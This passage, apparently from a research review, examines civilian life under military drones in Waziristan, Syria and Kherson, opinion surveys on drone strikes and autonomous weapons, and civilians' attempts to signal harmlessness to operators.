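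The fieldwork does not test whether any of these precautions worked. A woman who has never been attacked by a drone cannot tell whether her coat or car protected her or whether she was lucky. Before a journey, people also had to consider who else would be in the car. On 1 April 2022 a drone strike aimed at the poet Ferhad Merdê left him with minor injuries and killed his driver.

People's choice of clothes or car does not protect them when the target is a building. Strikes hit power stations, grain silos and bakeries, including all three bakeries in the town of Zirgan, according to a resident. In August 2022 a strike on a UN-affiliated educational centre killed five young women who were playing volleyball.

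In Waziristan, people heard drones for much of the day. Ledeganck found that people in northeastern Syria knew drones were not always overhead but could hardly ever tell when one was. Because they could not rely on sound to warn them, they had to dress and drive every day as though an operator were watching.

### Kherson: staying out of sight

Three investigations cover Kherson and the surrounding region. Human Rights Watch carried out most of its interviews in the city in November 2024 and analysed 83 attack videos from Telegram channels linked to the Russian military. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) verified 3,030 civilian casualties from short-range drones across Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, visited front-line areas and reviewed more than 100 videos from Kherson region. *Killzone*, a report by Poberezhnyi, Harary and colleagues for the Ukrainian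 war-crimes organisation Truth Hounds, draws on 39 interviews with survivors and witnesses along 400 kilometres of the lower Dnipro.

The videos make this evidence stronger than the evidence from Waziristan or Syria because they show what the operator could see. But the Russian channels chose which attacks to post, and in most of the videos of attacks on vehicles, Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the vehicle was civilian. Ukrainian soldiers do use civilian cars. Ukrainian drone footage from occupied territory, where HRMMU counted 61 civilians killed and 282 injured, is not public, so nobody can make the same check there.

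Even so, all three investigations found that Russian operators deliberately attacked civilians. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 strikes in the riverside districts of Antonivka and Dniprovskyi that appeared to target civilians or their property deliberately. HRMMU concluded that the attacks in some areas were consistent with a policy of targeting any person or vehicle there, and noted that some operators seemed to attack the first moving vehicle they saw.

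Because drones attacked cars so often, some people gave up driving. Nastya, an ambulance medic in Antonivka, began cycling to work after drones damaged all her neighbours' cars, although drones attacked cyclists too. Along the river, people told Poberezhnyi and colleagues that they preferred to walk. Others thought it safer to drive fast. Vadym Lytvynenko drove his mother to and from work every day at 80 to 100 kilometres an hour and prayed before each trip. In the Stanislav community west of the city, drivers carried a good spare wheel, a pump and a jack so a puncture would not leave them stranded in the open.

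Drones began attacking grocery stores and delivery vans in June 2024, and the last store in Antonivka shut that November, according to the daughter of a shopkeeper killed by a drone. The nearest supermarket was seven kilometres away. Buses had stopped running to much of the district, so in one area a few neighbours took turns driving out once or twice a week with everyone's shopping lists. Nastya's street still had one shop, which sold only vodka and cigarettes. Concrete blocks surrounded it, and she and her neighbours used it as a shelter on their way out of the district.

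People tried to make their houses look empty. Residents told Poberezhnyi and colleagues that they hung out their washing at night, kept the door shut and spent little time in the yard. Mowing the grass or mending a roof could attract a drone operator's attention, so they put off both. Most events in the city of Kherson moved into basements and shelters.

Nets are the main defence that does not require people to hide. By 2026 volunteers and officials had hung netting, some of it old fishing net, over many of Kherson's streets to form tunnels. A net can stop a small drone or set off its explosive before it reaches anyone. After drones knocked out three of the four transformer substations in Vyshchetarasivka, a village upriver from Kherson, the authorities covered the fourth with netting. According to a resident, three drones then attacked it, but workers replaced the torn net between hits and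 saved the transformer.

Many people left. The city council told Human Rights Watch that the population of Antonivka fell from 4,570 in May 2024 to 2,300 in mid-December, and that 1,700 people had left since the start of November. Several former residents said the lack of electricity and heating was the deciding reason they left, which would help explain why so many went as winter began. Drones had caused some of that shortage by hitting substations and generators, and the council said attacks had stopped workers from repairing 37 damaged water sites. The head of the Dniprovskyi district council estimated that older people made up 65 to 80% of those who remained in the two districts.

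Zabrisky's *Two Years On, the World Witnesses Human Safari in Kherson* quotes more recent figures from the regional military administration, and the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine gives others in *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). The table lists both sets alongside the older counts.

| Area and period | Weapons counted | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Source |
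|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Ukraine, February 2022 to April 2025 | Short-range drones | 395 | 2,635 | HRMMU |
| Kherson region (Ukrainian-held part), same period | Short-range drones | 179 | 1,481 | HRMMU |
| City of Kherson, May to mid-December 2024 | Drones | 30 | 483 | City council, in Human Rights Watch |
| Kherson region, July 2026 | FPV drones | 29 | 395 | Regional administration, in Zabrisky |
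| All Ukraine, October 2026 | All weapons | 372 | 1,981 | UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine |

The rows come from different bodies with different standards of proof, so the comparison is rough. Still, the 29 deaths in July 2026 equal about a sixth of all the drone deaths UN monitors verified in the region over the 38 months to April 2025. Drones have overtaken artillery as the main danger there. They caused 70% of the civilian casualties in Kherson in January 2025, and in July 2026 FPV drones alone caused more than 90% of the region's civilian deaths and 85% of its injuries.

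Counts of attacks are less useful than counts of casualties. *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026) reports the governor's figure of up to 6,500 drone strikes a week in the region, but prosecutors recorded 2,614 attacks in the whole country in the first seven months of 2026. The governor is probably counting every drone that arrives, and the prosecutors only the attacks that led to a criminal case.

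The danger shows little sign of passing. Officials in Kyiv said Russia had resumed its attacks on the Kherson region by 2 November, after a truce ended (Euronews, *Russia resumes attacks on Ukraine's Kherson region after truce ends*, 2026). In December, Vivdych reported in *Three days of daylight drones* (2026) that civilian deaths from all weapons across Ukraine had already passed the 2025 total, with two months of 2026 still to count. About 140,000 people still live in Kherson.

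### When looking harmless helps

People in Waziristan and northeastern Syria had good reason to care how they looked from above. Operators there chose targets among the people they saw, however badly, so someone who looked less like a fighter may have been a little safer. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, estimated that American drones had killed between 2,562 and 3,325 people in Pakistan by September 2012, including 474 to 881 civilians. Those figures rest largely on press reports, which often repeated officials' descriptions of the dead as militants, but if they are roughly right, operators were not picking people at random.

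In Kherson, looking harmless gives little protection. HRMMU interviewed people who had trusted that no operator would attack an unarmed person in ordinary clothes doing ordinary things. They were shocked when drones attacked them anyway. Drones hit people who were feeding dogs, fishing or waiting for a bus, and also hit some who tried to signal to the operator. Residents started hiding only after the first attacks on civilians. Poberezhnyi and colleagues report that many had assumed such an accurate weapon would spare them.

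Appearance may still matter, even there. About two-thirds of civilian drone casualties in Ukraine were men, compared with 50 to 55% of the casualties from other weapons in Kherson region. HRMMU suggests that operators may assume men are soldiers. Men may also spend more time driving or working outdoors near the front, but the bulletin has no figures on exposure to check this.

If operators do make that assumption, protective equipment could attract drones. One journalist in Kherson stopped wearing body armour in the summer of 2024 to avoid attracting them, while another kept wearing it on assignments. A jammer on a car roof can break a nearby drone's radio link, but it is military technology, and an operator who sees one may conclude that the car belongs to the army.

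Hiding has a similar drawback. People along the Dnipro have learned not to hang washing outside or mow their lawns, which are among the clearer signs that a family lives in a house. That makes sense if the drone operator is willing to kill civilians, but to an operator who is trying to avoid them, an apparently abandoned house near the front looks more like a place where soldiers might be sheltering.

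### Rescue and the second strike

In all three places, people came to fear a second strike on whoever came to help after the first, which soldiers and journalists call a "double tap". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigated 18 reported attacks on rescuers and mourners in Waziristan and independently confirmed 12. Witnesses told Stanford/NYU that, for fear of a second strike, nobody approached a strike site for half an hour, or for two or three hours. One humanitarian organisation made its staff wait six hours. The journalist Noor Behram said that only three or four volunteers would go in, knowing they might die.

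An operator may fire a second missile to hit rescuers or to finish off a target that the first one missed. Hayatullah Ayoub Khan was driving in North Waziristan when a missile narrowly missed the car ahead of him and damaged it. He walked towards the car, and someone inside shouted at him to get away. As he went back to his own car, a second missile destroyed the damaged one. The operator was most likely finishing off the original target. Behram's account of missiles hitting rescuers five or ten minutes after the first strike fits a deliberate attack on rescuers much better. A villager deciding whether to approach a burning car cannot tell which is about to happen, so he has to wait either way.

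In northeastern Syria, a mother of five whom Ledeganck calls S. went with friends to the village of Taqil Baqil one November night to help the victims of a strike and speak to the media. A second wave of strikes hit them when they arrived, and one of her friends burned to death in the car.

The evidence from Kherson is the most detailed because the attackers filmed their attacks. Human Rights Watch interviewed six ambulance workers who were attacked in five incidents, three of them on the way to people already wounded by drones. On the evening of 28 October 2024, a crew reached two such people in Antonivka. A Russian video shows a drone returning to the spot, hovering above the ambulance and at least five people around it, then dropping the munition that killed the doctor, Serhiy Kuchirenko. The drone had a thermal camera, which may not have shown the ambulance's painted markings in the dark.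 Darkness cannot explain an attack on 27 August, when a drone followed a marked ambulance in daylight and dropped a munition in front of it.

By April 2025 HRMMU had recorded at least 29 attacks on ambulances and emergency crews in Ukrainian-held territory. Rescue workers in Kherson now ask the military whether any drones are nearby before they set out, but one said a drone could still turn up within five minutes of their arrival. In the most dangerous streets, police fetch the wounded in armoured vehicles. They took an hour to reach Valeriy Sukhenko and Anastasia Rusol, a couple whom drones had wounded at home in Antonivka. When shelling killed one woman's neighbour and left the body under a collapsed wall, the mortuary service told her to dig it out herself and bring it to the main road.

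### Mental health

Witnesses in all three places describe similar symptoms. In Waziristan, they told Stanford/NYU about sleeplessness, nightmares, loss of appetite, fits of anger and panic at ordinary noises. Behram said children screamed and dropped to the floor when somebody banged a door. In Syria, S. could no longer sleep because a plane came whenever she closed her eyes. In Kherson, the aid driver Volodymyr Mikhin listened for drones for 15 minutes before he left the house and usually fell asleep from exhaustion at two or three in the morning.

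The clinicians' accounts come from Pakistan. One psychiatrist said his patients from Waziristan had "anticipatory anxiety", a constant worry about a future attack that they could do nothing to prevent. He and others had also diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person relives a traumatic event, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge. Patients tended to arrive with headaches, backache or indigestion, and the clinician learned about a drone strike only after asking whether anything terrible had happened to them. One woman had shaking fits after she saw a strike destroy a house near her own.

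These clinicians were better placed to recognise the symptoms than to identify their cause. They gave no patient numbers, and they saw only people who managed to reach them from a region with one doctor for every 6,762 inhabitants. Patients from a war zone will usually report a traumatic event if a doctor asks about one, whether or not it caused symptoms such as backache. Several witnesses also blamed drones for itchy eyes and skin, particularly in children. Stress can cause itching, but Stanford/NYU could not tell whether the cause was stress, something physical in the strikes or something else.

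A validated scale would help with part of this problem. It is a fixed set of questions whose scores researchers have checked against clinicians' diagnoses, so they can compare groups of people. The Stanford and NYU team, Ledeganck and Human Rights Watch used neither a validated scale nor a comparison group. Poberezhnyi and colleagues cite another study of people under drones that found emotional breakdowns, fainting, poor appetite and people waking at night with hallucinations about drones. This list closely matches the one from Waziristan, so it may restate the same interviews rather than provide independent support.

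Some harms are easier to attribute to drones than others. Drones wounded Sukhenko and Rusol, a couple, and burned down their house. When they spoke to Human Rights Watch nine days later, Sukhenko was having nightmares and Rusol felt disoriented. It was too early to diagnose PTSD, which requires symptoms to last for more than a month, but the drones had clearly caused their distress, and no comparison group is needed to establish that. They also had a practical reason to leave Antonivka, since the explosions had damaged their hearing and they could no longer hear a drone coming.

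The effect of drones' mere presence on people not directly affected by a strike is much harder to measure. The best evidence is testimony from people whose fear came and went with the drones, since background shelling or poverty would not follow the same schedule. Saeed Yayha, a labourer in Waziristan, said that when drones were overhead he quarrelled with everyone and sat up at night looking at a light. But shrapnel had injured him at Datta Khel, and the noise may have frightened him because it reminded him of that day. A woman who had never seen a strike said she was also terrified whenever she heard a drone, and hid under her scarf with her hands over her ears. Her account suggests that the sound alone can cause fear, though she had certainly heard about the strikes.

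People's memories of life before the drones are less reliable evidence. In the Stanford/NYU interviews, nearly everyone who said community life had got worse dated the change to the start of the drone strikes. But the Pakistani army and armed groups were fighting in the same districts in those years, and people who have since lost relatives may remember the time before as happier than it was.

Scores on a validated scale would also be hard to interpret. HRMMU describes front-line residents as living in "hypervigilance", always listening for drones. PTSD questionnaires count constant alertness as a symptom, but in Antonivka it also helps people stay alive. A high score there could mean illness, good judgement, or both. Researchers could help separate the two by surveying the same people again months after they move out of drone range, when constant alertness is no longer useful to them.

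Researchers may be able to separate the effects of drones from those of shelling in Kherson itself, because rain hampers small drones much more than artillery. If residents slept better on wet nights than on dry ones while the shelling stayed the same, drones would be the likely reason, although rain also muffles the noise. Towns also keep coming within drone range for the first time, so researchers could survey the same households before and after, provided that they began before the first attack. The reach of short-range drones grew from about 10 to about 30 kilometres in the year before HRMMU published its bulletin in 2025, and Zabrisky reports that larger carrier drones now release FPV drones up to 60 kilometres behind the front.

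## What do opinion surveys show, among people under drones and people far from them?

Only surveys can show how many people in Waziristan shared the views of drones that some families gave in interviews. Several teams tried to measure opinion in Pakistan's tribal areas, seven districts on the Afghan border where operators working for the CIA carried out American drone strikes. Support for the strikes ranged from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds of respondents, depending on who asked and how.

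### Surveys of people under the drones

Talat Farooq, a Pakistani researcher, surveyed 400 people from the tribal areas through local contacts in two rounds, in June and September 2014. *Predators and Peace* (Farooq, Lucas and Wolff, 2020) reports that 54% thought strikes killed more civilians than terrorists, and 65% did not think drones were effective at disrupting terrorism.

Between the June and September rounds, the share of people who said drones did the most damage to daily life and stability fell from 38% to 21%, while the share who said the Pakistani army's campaign did rose from 37% to 56%. The army had launched an offensive in North Waziristan that June. The September round included more people who had recently fled the offensive, which probably explains much of the change. A lull in American strikes cannot explain why fewer people blamed drones, because the strikes had resumed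 in June after a pause of about six months.

The largest survey, four years earlier, was New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow's *Public Opinion in Pakistan's Tribal Regions* (2010). Interviewers from a Pakistani organisation called CAMP questioned 1,000 adults face to face in 120 villages across all seven districts; another 294 people refused. Asked about "United States military drone strikes by air", 75% were opposed, nearly all of them strongly, and 22% were in favour. Almost half thought the strikes largely killed civilians, 16% thought they killed militants, and a third said both. The pollsters put the margin of error at three percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because they interviewed about eight people in each village and neighbours tend to agree, but it could not account for the gap of more than 50 points between opposition and support.

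A 2009 survey by the Aryana Institute for Regional Research and Advocacy (AIRRA), a think tank of researchers and political activists, had contrasting results. AIRRA sent 25 researchers to five places in Waziristan and the neighbouring district of Kurram, where they handed out 650 written questionnaires and 550 people answered. *A survey of Drone Attacks in Pakistan* (Taj, 2010) reports that 55% said the attacks did not bring "fear and terror in the common people", 52% thought they were accurate, and 60% said the strikes damaged militant organisations. AIRRA did not ask whether people supported the strikes.

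Taj, a member of AIRRA, asked about drone strikes in conversations with more than 2,000 people from the tribal areas. A little under two-thirds wanted the strikes to continue because the army could not or would not retake the territory from the Taliban. The figure is a poor guide to the population as a whole because it covers only people Taj met or kept in touch with, and Taj was a prominent critic of the Taliban.

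The political scientist Aqil Shah reached a similar conclusion from interviews in which most people supported the strikes, according to an article reprinted by The Quint. Shah also cites a 2011 survey in which 63% of respondents in the tribal areas said drone strikes were never justified, but support was highest in North Waziristan, where most of the strikes took place. CRSS's *CIA Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, written after October 2017, by which time strikes had become rare, again found mixed views in the tribal areas.

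Pakistanis elsewhere were more hostile. IVN's *US drone attacks killing hundreds of civilians in Pakistan* (2010) cites a Gallup Pakistan poll in which only 9% supported the strikes. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 67% of Pakistanis opposed drone attacks, saying they killed too many innocent people. Shah (Carnegie Endowment, 2016) calls Pew's data "deeply misleading" because most of its respondents lived in cities that drones did not strike.

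### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement comes from who could answer. Taj, in *An unethical survey on FATA* (Federally Administered Tribal Areas), objects that many residents had fled by the summer of 2010, including everyone in the Mehsud tribe's part of South Waziristan. The poll's figures support this objection. Its 1,000 respondents named more than 40 tribes, but none said they were Mehsud, one of the largest tribes in Waziristan. Local conditions also kept the interviewers from questioning any women in North or South Waziristan.

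AIRRA's sample was narrow in a different way, because its respondents worked in business, education, health or transport and had to fill in a form. In the 2010 poll, 29% of respondents had never been to school, and few of those could have completed AIRRA's form without help.

Many respondents in the 2010 poll probably did not live under drones. About 95% of American strikes between 2004 and 2016 hit North or South Waziristan, but the pollsters spread their interviews across all seven districts in proportion to population. Only 27% of respondents belonged to the Wazir or Dawar tribes, the main tribes of Waziristan apart from the Mehsuds. The published results do not separate the two Waziristan districts from the other five, so a majority there could have favoured drones even though 75% of all respondents opposed them.

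Fear also affected what people were willing to say, but it is hard to tell by how much. Wazir (2017), in *Exploring the drone syndrome*, describes the Taliban killing tribesmen they suspected of spying for the Americans, often because a man was carrying some kind of electronic chip. Taj argues that nobody in areas under militant control could honestly support drones in a survey and expect to live. But drones were the safest of three subjects for one person Farooq interviewed in an intelligence office, who cut the conversation short and said, "Please only quote me on the drones not the army or the TTP", meaning the Pakistani Taliban.

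However, most respondents in 2010 do not seem to have been too frightened to criticise militants. About 69% said they opposed the presence of Pakistani Taliban fighters, an answer that could also have got them killed. Some people did avoid that question, with 12% refusing to answer or saying they did not know, compared with 3% on the drone question. Praising drones may still have been more dangerous than criticising the Taliban, because it could make someone look like an informer. Fear probably reduced the recorded support for drones, but it is unlikely to explain most of the opposition.

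Criticising the army would also have been risky. Taj says displaced people accused soldiers of deliberately killing civilians and sparing militants, yet 69% of respondents in the 2010 poll backed the army's pursuit of militants. Some of those respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the army to a stranger.

Question wording explains much of the remaining difference. People answered differently depending on what the question led them to compare drones with.

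| What people were asked | Alternative in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you support or oppose American drone strikes? (New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow) | None | 22% support, 75% oppose |
| Should the Pakistani military launch its own drone strikes? (same poll) | Pakistani instead of American control | 38% yes, 34% never, 13% neither |
| Should the Pakistani military carry out targeted strikes on militants? (AIRRA, in Taj) | Action by the army | 70% yes, 30% no |
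| What does most damage to daily life and stability? (Farooq and colleagues, June, then September 2014) | Army operations, among others | Drones 38%, then 21%; army 37%, then 56% |
| Should the Americans continue the strikes? (Taj's conversations) | Continued Taliban control | A little under two-thirds yes |

Many people evidently objected to the strikes partly because the United States carried them out. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's former president, told Farooq that American drone attacks promoted terrorism, but he also said, "I wish we (Pakistan) had drones".

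Taj and Shah conclude that many residents preferred drones to Taliban rule or an army offensive that would drive them from their homes. An article in War on the Rocks, also based on interviews, similarly reports that missed targets and civilian deaths made people afraid of drones in the early years, but that hatred of the Pakistani Taliban later turned into support for the strikes. The New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow, however, conclude that residents rejected the strikes and wanted the Pakistani army to fight the militants alone.

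Both conclusions can be right, because someone may want the drones gone and still fear what the Taliban would do without them. The 2010 poll is the best evidence for the tribal areas as a whole, and it shows clear opposition to American strikes. Support in North Waziristan was probably higher than that poll suggests, but no random-sample survey has shown that it reached a majority.

Activists were involved on both sides of this dispute. The political scientist Christine Fair criticised the Stanford/NYU study for taking money and help from an anti-drone organisation. AIRRA opposed the Taliban, which is a reason to be equally cautious about its findings.

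### Do strikes help militants recruit?

Critics often argue that drone strikes create more militants than they kill, an effect known as blowback. The argument draws on *badal*, the Pashtun duty to avenge an injustice. If a missile kills a boy's family, he owes them revenge, and a militant group offers him the means. A Pakistani senator described nearly the same case to Farooq. Many of the other people in Farooq's 30 interviews, including tribesmen and former officials, also said that strikes drove people towards militancy.

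Farooq's survey gives some support to this idea. In June, 23% of respondents said the main effect of strikes was a rise in terrorism, and in September 37% did. Farooq and colleagues describe this as circumstantial evidence of some blowback from both the army's campaign and drones.

Shah conducted more interviews than Farooq and found no evidence that drones helped militant groups recruit. Farooq and colleagues say they have no reason to doubt this finding, and suggest that the two studies talked to different people. That is plausible, because Farooq's interviewees included politicians, diplomats and security officials, some of whom had an interest in blaming American drones for an insurgency that Pakistan had failed to stop.

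But neither study observed recruitment. People told the researchers what they believed, and few would have known why a particular young man joined the Taliban. Terrorism could also rise without new recruits, even if the groups were shrinking, because militants killed elders and suspected informers after strikes.

The 2010 poll suggests that anger at the United States did not usually become support for militant groups. About 59% of respondents said suicide attacks on the American military were often or sometimes justified, but only 12% said the same of attacks on Pakistani soldiers and police. Fewer than 1% said they would vote for al-Qaeda or the Pakistani Taliban. But an armed group needs only a few hundred volunteers, and a survey of 1,000 people cannot detect so few.

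The case for strong blowback in the tribal areas is therefore weak, but strikes may have helped recruitment elsewhere. A senior army officer told Farooq that drones radicalised Pakistanis who lived far from the strikes. To settle the question, researchers would need to know where recruits came from and when they joined, and compare struck villages with similar villages that drones had not hit.

### Publics far from the machines

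Human operators steered the drones over Waziristan, but surveys in countries far from such strikes have mostly asked about AI and autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their predictions and methods before collecting the data.

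On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were. Three involved killing: identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The other three were analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications.

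A machine that kills without a person approving each attack was the least popular option in every country. Its average score fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). In the other eight countries, the average respondent leaned slightly towards accepting it.

People's general view of AI was the best predictor of their support for military AI. Support was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on a seven-point measure of how much they thought AI benefits society, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of willingness to use military force. People who thought AI was risky were also slightly more supportive (0.10 per point), which the researchers had not expected. Some respondents may have wanted their own country to have a dangerous technology because its rivals would have it.

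Moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions were almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined (-0.01). They were more strongly related to support for the autonomous lethal system alone, in a follow-up analysis that was not preregistered. On a standardised scale, which makes the predictors comparable, the figure was -0.17 for moral objections and 0.74 for seeing benefits in AI. These are correlations, so they do not show that changing someone's mind about AI would change their view of weapons.

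Experiments show what changes people's minds better than surveys do. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a preregistered experiment that Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected opinion in much the same way in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it does not show how many people the information about risk swayed.

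Earlier polls asked only whether people opposed autonomous weapons. About 55% of Americans did in one survey, as did 61% of respondents across several countries in another. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans, showed that this opposition could weaken easily. Respondents read about a UN-backed operation against insurgents and chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Many switched to the autonomous drone when they read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. An explicit statement that commanders would be responsible for civilian deaths had no clear effect.

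Arai and Matsumoto (2023), in *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, found that respondents in Japan were more likely to use autonomous weapons than not. They analysed 445 of 1,200 responses after checking for quality. But their scenario strongly favoured the weapons. In it, sending soldiers would cause 210 casualties, 100 of them civilians, while sending autonomous weapons would cause 100 in total and none on the respondent's own side.

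### Can distant opinion stand in for exposed people?

Pakistan provides a rough test of whether opinion far from drones is a guide to opinion under them. Gallup found 9% support nationally, the 2010 poll found 22% in the tribal areas, and the 2011 survey found the most support in North Waziristan. The questions differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the national poll probably overstates hostility to drones in North Waziristan. If a national poll is a poor guide to one region of the same country, a survey in Germany or Japan is unlikely to be a better guide to opinion in Kherson.

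The experiments also ask respondents to take the attacker's side. In the Japanese scenario, the respondent is a decision-maker for one of the two countries at war. In the American one, a commander is choosing between drones, and the respondent knows how often each makes mistakes. People living under drones don't know these error rates. If the operator or the software mistakes them for fighters, they need a way to correct the mistake, and a weapon with a lower error rate may not give them one. A respondent could reasonably choose the more accurate weapon without considering that need.

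Similarly, the surveys in the tribal areas covered approval, accuracy, fear and blame, but not whether people could tell a watching drone from one about to strike, or whether they had tried to show an operator that they were harmless. Approval is a poor substitute for either measure. Most of Shah's interviewees supported the strikes, but almost a quarter reported psychological harm.

One North Waziristan resident quoted in War on the Rocks did explain why he felt safe under the drones. He had watched them overhead daily for weeks without seeing a strike, and he said the operators had no reason to attack his village because no militants lived nearby. He had worked out a rule for what the operators wanted, whereas Stanford/NYU's witnesses could not and stopped gathering. A survey could measure how common each response is by asking people what they thought the last drone they noticed would do,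 what they did, and what happened next.

None of the surveys described here sampled people in Ukraine, Gaza, Yemen or Somalia, and Jungherr and colleagues list the absence of active conflict zones as one of their study's limits. Kherson would be a good place to start filling this gap, because residents of the Ukrainian-held city can criticise Russian drones without fearing punishment by armed men, as some people in Waziristan did. Researchers would also have to find people who have left the city, since those most afraid of drones may have been among the first to go.

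## Can a civilian show a drone or robot that they are harmless?

Some civilians have made themselves understood to an operator with a gesture, a passport or a few words written in snow. In those cases the operator was on the civilian's side and had time to look. Where an operator seems to have meant to attack, even a clear signal made no difference. This evidence comes from individual encounters, nearly all in Ukraine and Gaza, because the surveys in Pakistan did not cover the question. As far as the accounts show, a person was steering every machine in them.

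### When the exchange worked

In June 2022 Russian troops fired on a car in Kharkiv region and badly wounded Andriy Bohomaz, who was driving with his wife, Valeriia Ponomaryova, to fetch his parents from Bakhmut. A Ukrainian crew saw the attack through a drone. They could not send a rescue team because Russian positions were about 30 metres away. Instead, they tried to lead her out with a quadcopter. She begged it for help but did not understand that she should follow it, according to *Ukraine* (2023), a report from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting. She kept pointing at her husband for about 20 minutes, so she may instead have understood but refused to leave him.

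When the quadcopter came back to recharge, the crew wrote "Follow me" on a piece of paper and attached it. Ponomaryova then followed the drone through minefields to the Ukrainian lines. Her husband, whom Russian soldiers had left for dead in a ditch, came round more than a day later and walked there himself. Ponomaryova's own signals had worked straight away, since the crew never seem to have doubted that she was a civilian in trouble, but the crew struggled to make her understand them until they sent the note.

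Kateryna Krupich needed only a gesture to show a drone operator that she was harmless. In June 2023, after the Kakhovka dam broke, she and her two children spent almost 24 hours in an attic near the Russian-occupied town of Oleshky without food or drinking water. She heard a drone, realised that it was Ukrainian, leaned out of the window and raised both hands as if in prayer. *Drone-wielding 'Santa' saves Ukraine family from flood* (Silina, 2023) reports that the drone came back several times with food, and with a note promising evacuation. Its operator, a border guard with the call sign Santa, said that when you see a mother with two children "you instantly make a decision". He also said that it was no problem to replace a grenade with a bottle of water because they weigh the same.

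In January 2026 an elderly woman in Kostiantynivka, a front-line city in Donetsk region, wrote "Please, I ask for bread" in the snow near her house. According to Pavliuk, in *Please, I ask for bread*, a 19-year-old Ukrainian pilot photographed the message, asked his commanders for permission to help, and dropped bread and biscuits. A new message later appeared that read "Thank you". The pilot was sure that she had been writing to Ukrainians and not to Russians, but a Russian operator could have seen the same words and learned that somebody lived there, which people along the Dnipro try to hide by hanging out their washing at night.

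The operators could see that these women needed help. The woman who walked onto the Antonivskyi Bridge in June 2024 had a harder task, because she was coming towards Ukrainian soldiers from Russian-held territory. When she noticed a drone following her, she held her Ukrainian passport up to its camera. The operator guided her to soldiers, who took her on by boat. UNITED24 Media's *AFU Drone Guides Ukrainian Woman to Safety Across Destroyed Bridge* gives the account of the soldiers involved, one of whom called the route a "gamble" for anyone else. The passport probably helped, but the operator had already been following her without attacking before she showed it.

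Antonina Horuzha, aged 77, had less need to prove she was harmless than the soldiers who used a robot to evacuate her. She was struggling to leave the ruins of Lyman in spring 2026 when a ground robot steered by Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps approached her. The operators had attached a scrap of blanket to it with the words "grandma, sit down". She did, and it carried her away from the front (Wilkins, 2026, *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot*).

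Most of these women were asking for something, not proving that they were harmless. Every case except the one at the bridge involved written messages, because a few words can state a request or an instruction more clearly than a gesture can. Time also mattered, as operators flew back and forth, went away to make a sign or waited for permission, and the rescue at the bridge took six hours.

### When a plain signal fails

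The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Yurii, the vegetable seller in Kherson, held up garlic and pointed to his produce. The FPV drone chased him around his truck for nearly 40 seconds, changing direction to follow him, then dived and exploded.

An FPV camera might not pick up a bulb of garlic, but a pilot who could follow a man around a truck would very likely see a vegetable stall. The signal most likely reached the pilot, who attacked anyway. Russia denies targeting civilians and had not commented on the attack when The Standard reported it.

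UN investigators found the same thing across Kherson region. For *They are hunting us* (2025), the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed 91 people and examined more than 300 videos of attacks, 124 of which it matched to a location. Most attacks took place in daylight, the victims were visibly civilian, and the operators could see them well. Some operators waited for a car to stop and its doors to open before they released the explosive. Operators who had that view and took that long did not need a clearer gesture to know that the people below were civilians.

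White flags have also failed to protect civilians. On 3 November 2025 an FPV drone killed two civilians and their dog as they walked under a white flag near the village of Kruhliakivka in Kharkiv region. Prosecutors opened a war-crimes investigation, according to Kyiv Independent's *Video shows Russian drone killing white flag-waving civilians and dog*. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two civilians walking with white flag and dog killed* (2025) reports that the Ukrainian brigade that released the footage said Russian forces had carried out the attack and filmed it to blame Ukraine. The flag is visible in the footage, but the pilot of the attacking drone may have had a worse picture. Coynash (2025), in *Russians murder civilians waving a white flag*, discusses the killing alongside the UN's findings on systematic Russian drone attacks, which make a deliberate strike more likely than a mistake.

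Russian media report a similar killing by a Ukrainian drone. In August 2026 the Russian state outlet Vesti carried an account from Vera Levchenko, a resident of Kostiantynivka, who said the drone killed a man while three men with white flags marked "civilians" were walking ahead of a group leaving the city. The account comes from one witness speaking to a Russian state news agency, which is weak evidence, but that is no reason to assume that Ukrainian pilots always honour white flags. The UN commission tried but failed to verify Russian allegations about Ukrainian drones in Kherson region because Russia did not cooperate.

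Some people rely on what they are doing to show that they are harmless. In June 2025, mourners in Gaza City found a quadcopter hovering over the cemetery where they had come to bury two sisters. Sadeq Abdelhafiz told Hijazi and Nassar (2026) that they went ahead because they were only holding a burial "and it was obvious". He said the quadcopter fired on them and killed Mustafa Mushtaha, the sisters' brother.

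| Place and date | What people did | Who was steering | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv region, June 2022 | Begged for help, pointed at a wounded man | Ukrainian soldiers | Led her out, after adding a written sign |
| Near Oleshky, June 2023 | Raised both hands as if in prayer | Ukrainian border guard | Dropped food and a note |
| Antonivskyi Bridge, June 2024 | Held up a passport | Ukrainian soldiers | Guided her to their positions |
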